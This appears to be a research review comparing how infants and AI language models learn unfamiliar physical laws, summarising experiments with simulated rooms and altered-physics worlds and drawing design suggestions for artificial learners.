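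In one room, red balls attracted each other with a force of 20/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them in bricks, the room's unit of length. In one report, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. The report did not count as a discovery, because that required the complete law and experiments to support every claim.

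Each model explored each room three times. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs in altered rooms (16.7%), and the other eleven models made none. This probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in seven runs and GPT-6-Astra in eight, but the judge rated the experimental support in every Claude report as insufficient. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, so the ranking depends heavily on how one model assesses evidence.

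In one room, a green ball took on the speed and direction of a red ball's launch 12 seconds after the launch, without any contact. An infant would find this law very strange, and GPT-6-Astra discovered it in two of three runs. In another room, balls swapped colours when they touched, which would violate Baillargeon's principle of persistence. After seeing a red and a blue ball change colour on contact, GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls to test whether each ball was simply flipping between red and blue. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping. No room contained an object that vanished and reappeared elsewhere.

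Telling GPT-6-Astra that there might be unusual rules, and giving it a clue, raised its discoveries from seven to twelve. Taking away its ability to build apparatus reduced the number to two. With only 42 runs in each condition, either difference could be due to chance. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because the model usually stopped after about 40 turns.

### Where language models fall back on ordinary physics

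*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, could work out unfamiliar physical laws and reason with them. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in a world with different physics. It then had to propose rules that explained the events, state the rules precisely, use them to predict new events, and look for errors in its own work. Each step took place in a new session, where the model saw only its earlier written answers. Each model made five attempts per world, and an attempt passed only if its rules and all its predictions were right.

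In the simplest world, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so the object stops as soon as the push ends. Six of 15 attempts passed. Three more had the right physics but failed because the rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini failed to infer the rules in four of its five attempts and reverted to the ordinary law, in which force produces acceleration. Six of 15 attempts also passed in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, where heavier things fall faster and a vacuum is impossible. The models sometimes brought in later ideas such as density, and Claude once predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum instead of rejecting the idea of one.

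No attempt passed in the third world, where every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% each second. The models made 60 numerical predictions and got the direction of change right every time, but 23 of the amounts were wrong. Most of these errors came from applying the 1% loss to the system's energy and calculating the other quantities from that. For example, a weight on a spring that swings 10 centimetres should swing 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. If the energy shrinks at that rate instead, the swing is 6.1 centimetres, because the energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

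These errors resemble those of Wang's older infants, whose knowledge of solid objects apparently kept them from learning that a tall cover hides less than a short one. But those infants showed no sign of learning the rule, whereas the language models often stated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one. In this way the models were more like the astronauts, who knew they were weightless and still moved too early. Across the three worlds, when an attempt contained an error, the model's review reported none at least two thirds of the time.

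### Design suggestions from infancy

Research on infants suggests building objects and continuity into artificial systems from the start. DeepMind's PLATO supports building in objects, since it learned ordinary physics better than a similar network without separate objects. The support is weaker under altered laws. In Yang and colleagues' rooms, all twelve language models received a list of separate objects and their positions, but eleven still discovered nothing. Nobody appears to have compared machines with and without built-in continuity in a world where objects teleport. A machine that wrongly assumes continuity there could, like the chicks, fail to learn from contrary examples.

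A built-in structure can also make a system's predictions consistent without making them correct. Gu and Yan tested a network designed to obey the general equations of mechanics. On one class of machines, it learned the wrong law in two of three training runs. Another network's predictions fitted a single mechanical law almost perfectly, but that law did not govern the machines the network had observed.

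There is more evidence for leaving quantities open, so that the system treats mass or friction as variable and measures it in each new setting. PhysiCalWorld's success with the ball and the puck supports this, as does Gu and Yan's finding that varying the density in training made a network take physics into account. They also showed a drawback of fixing a quantity too early, since a network trained on a robot arm with a single law made no use of recordings that showed a different one.

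Infants learn more about an object that has just surprised them, but the case for giving machines a similar tendency is still weak. In one of Yang and colleagues' rooms, a constant force pushed a red ball north but paused for ten seconds whenever the model pushed or threw something. When the ball started moving again by itself, GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned collision test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its plan after a similar restart. This compares only two runs, and the models differ in many other ways. Pak and colleagues rewarded their simulated chicks for finding things that were hard to predict, but most still failed to imprint.

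A learner that is too ready to see a new law can also misinterpret surprising events. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports for claiming a false anomaly or giving an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a decorative grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

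If a learner's abstract beliefs are revisable, evidence can change even a general principle, such as the contact principle. This is impossible for a learner that starts by giving the alternatives zero probability. Telling GPT-6-Astra that unusual rules might exist had an effect in the right direction, but the clue that came with the warning could explain it. A direct test would compare two machines that differ only in whether their general principles can change, and no published experiment seems to have done this. The orbit-predicting network shows the opposite danger of changing too easily, because fine-tuning it on a narrow set of examples made it lose what it had learned from a wider set.
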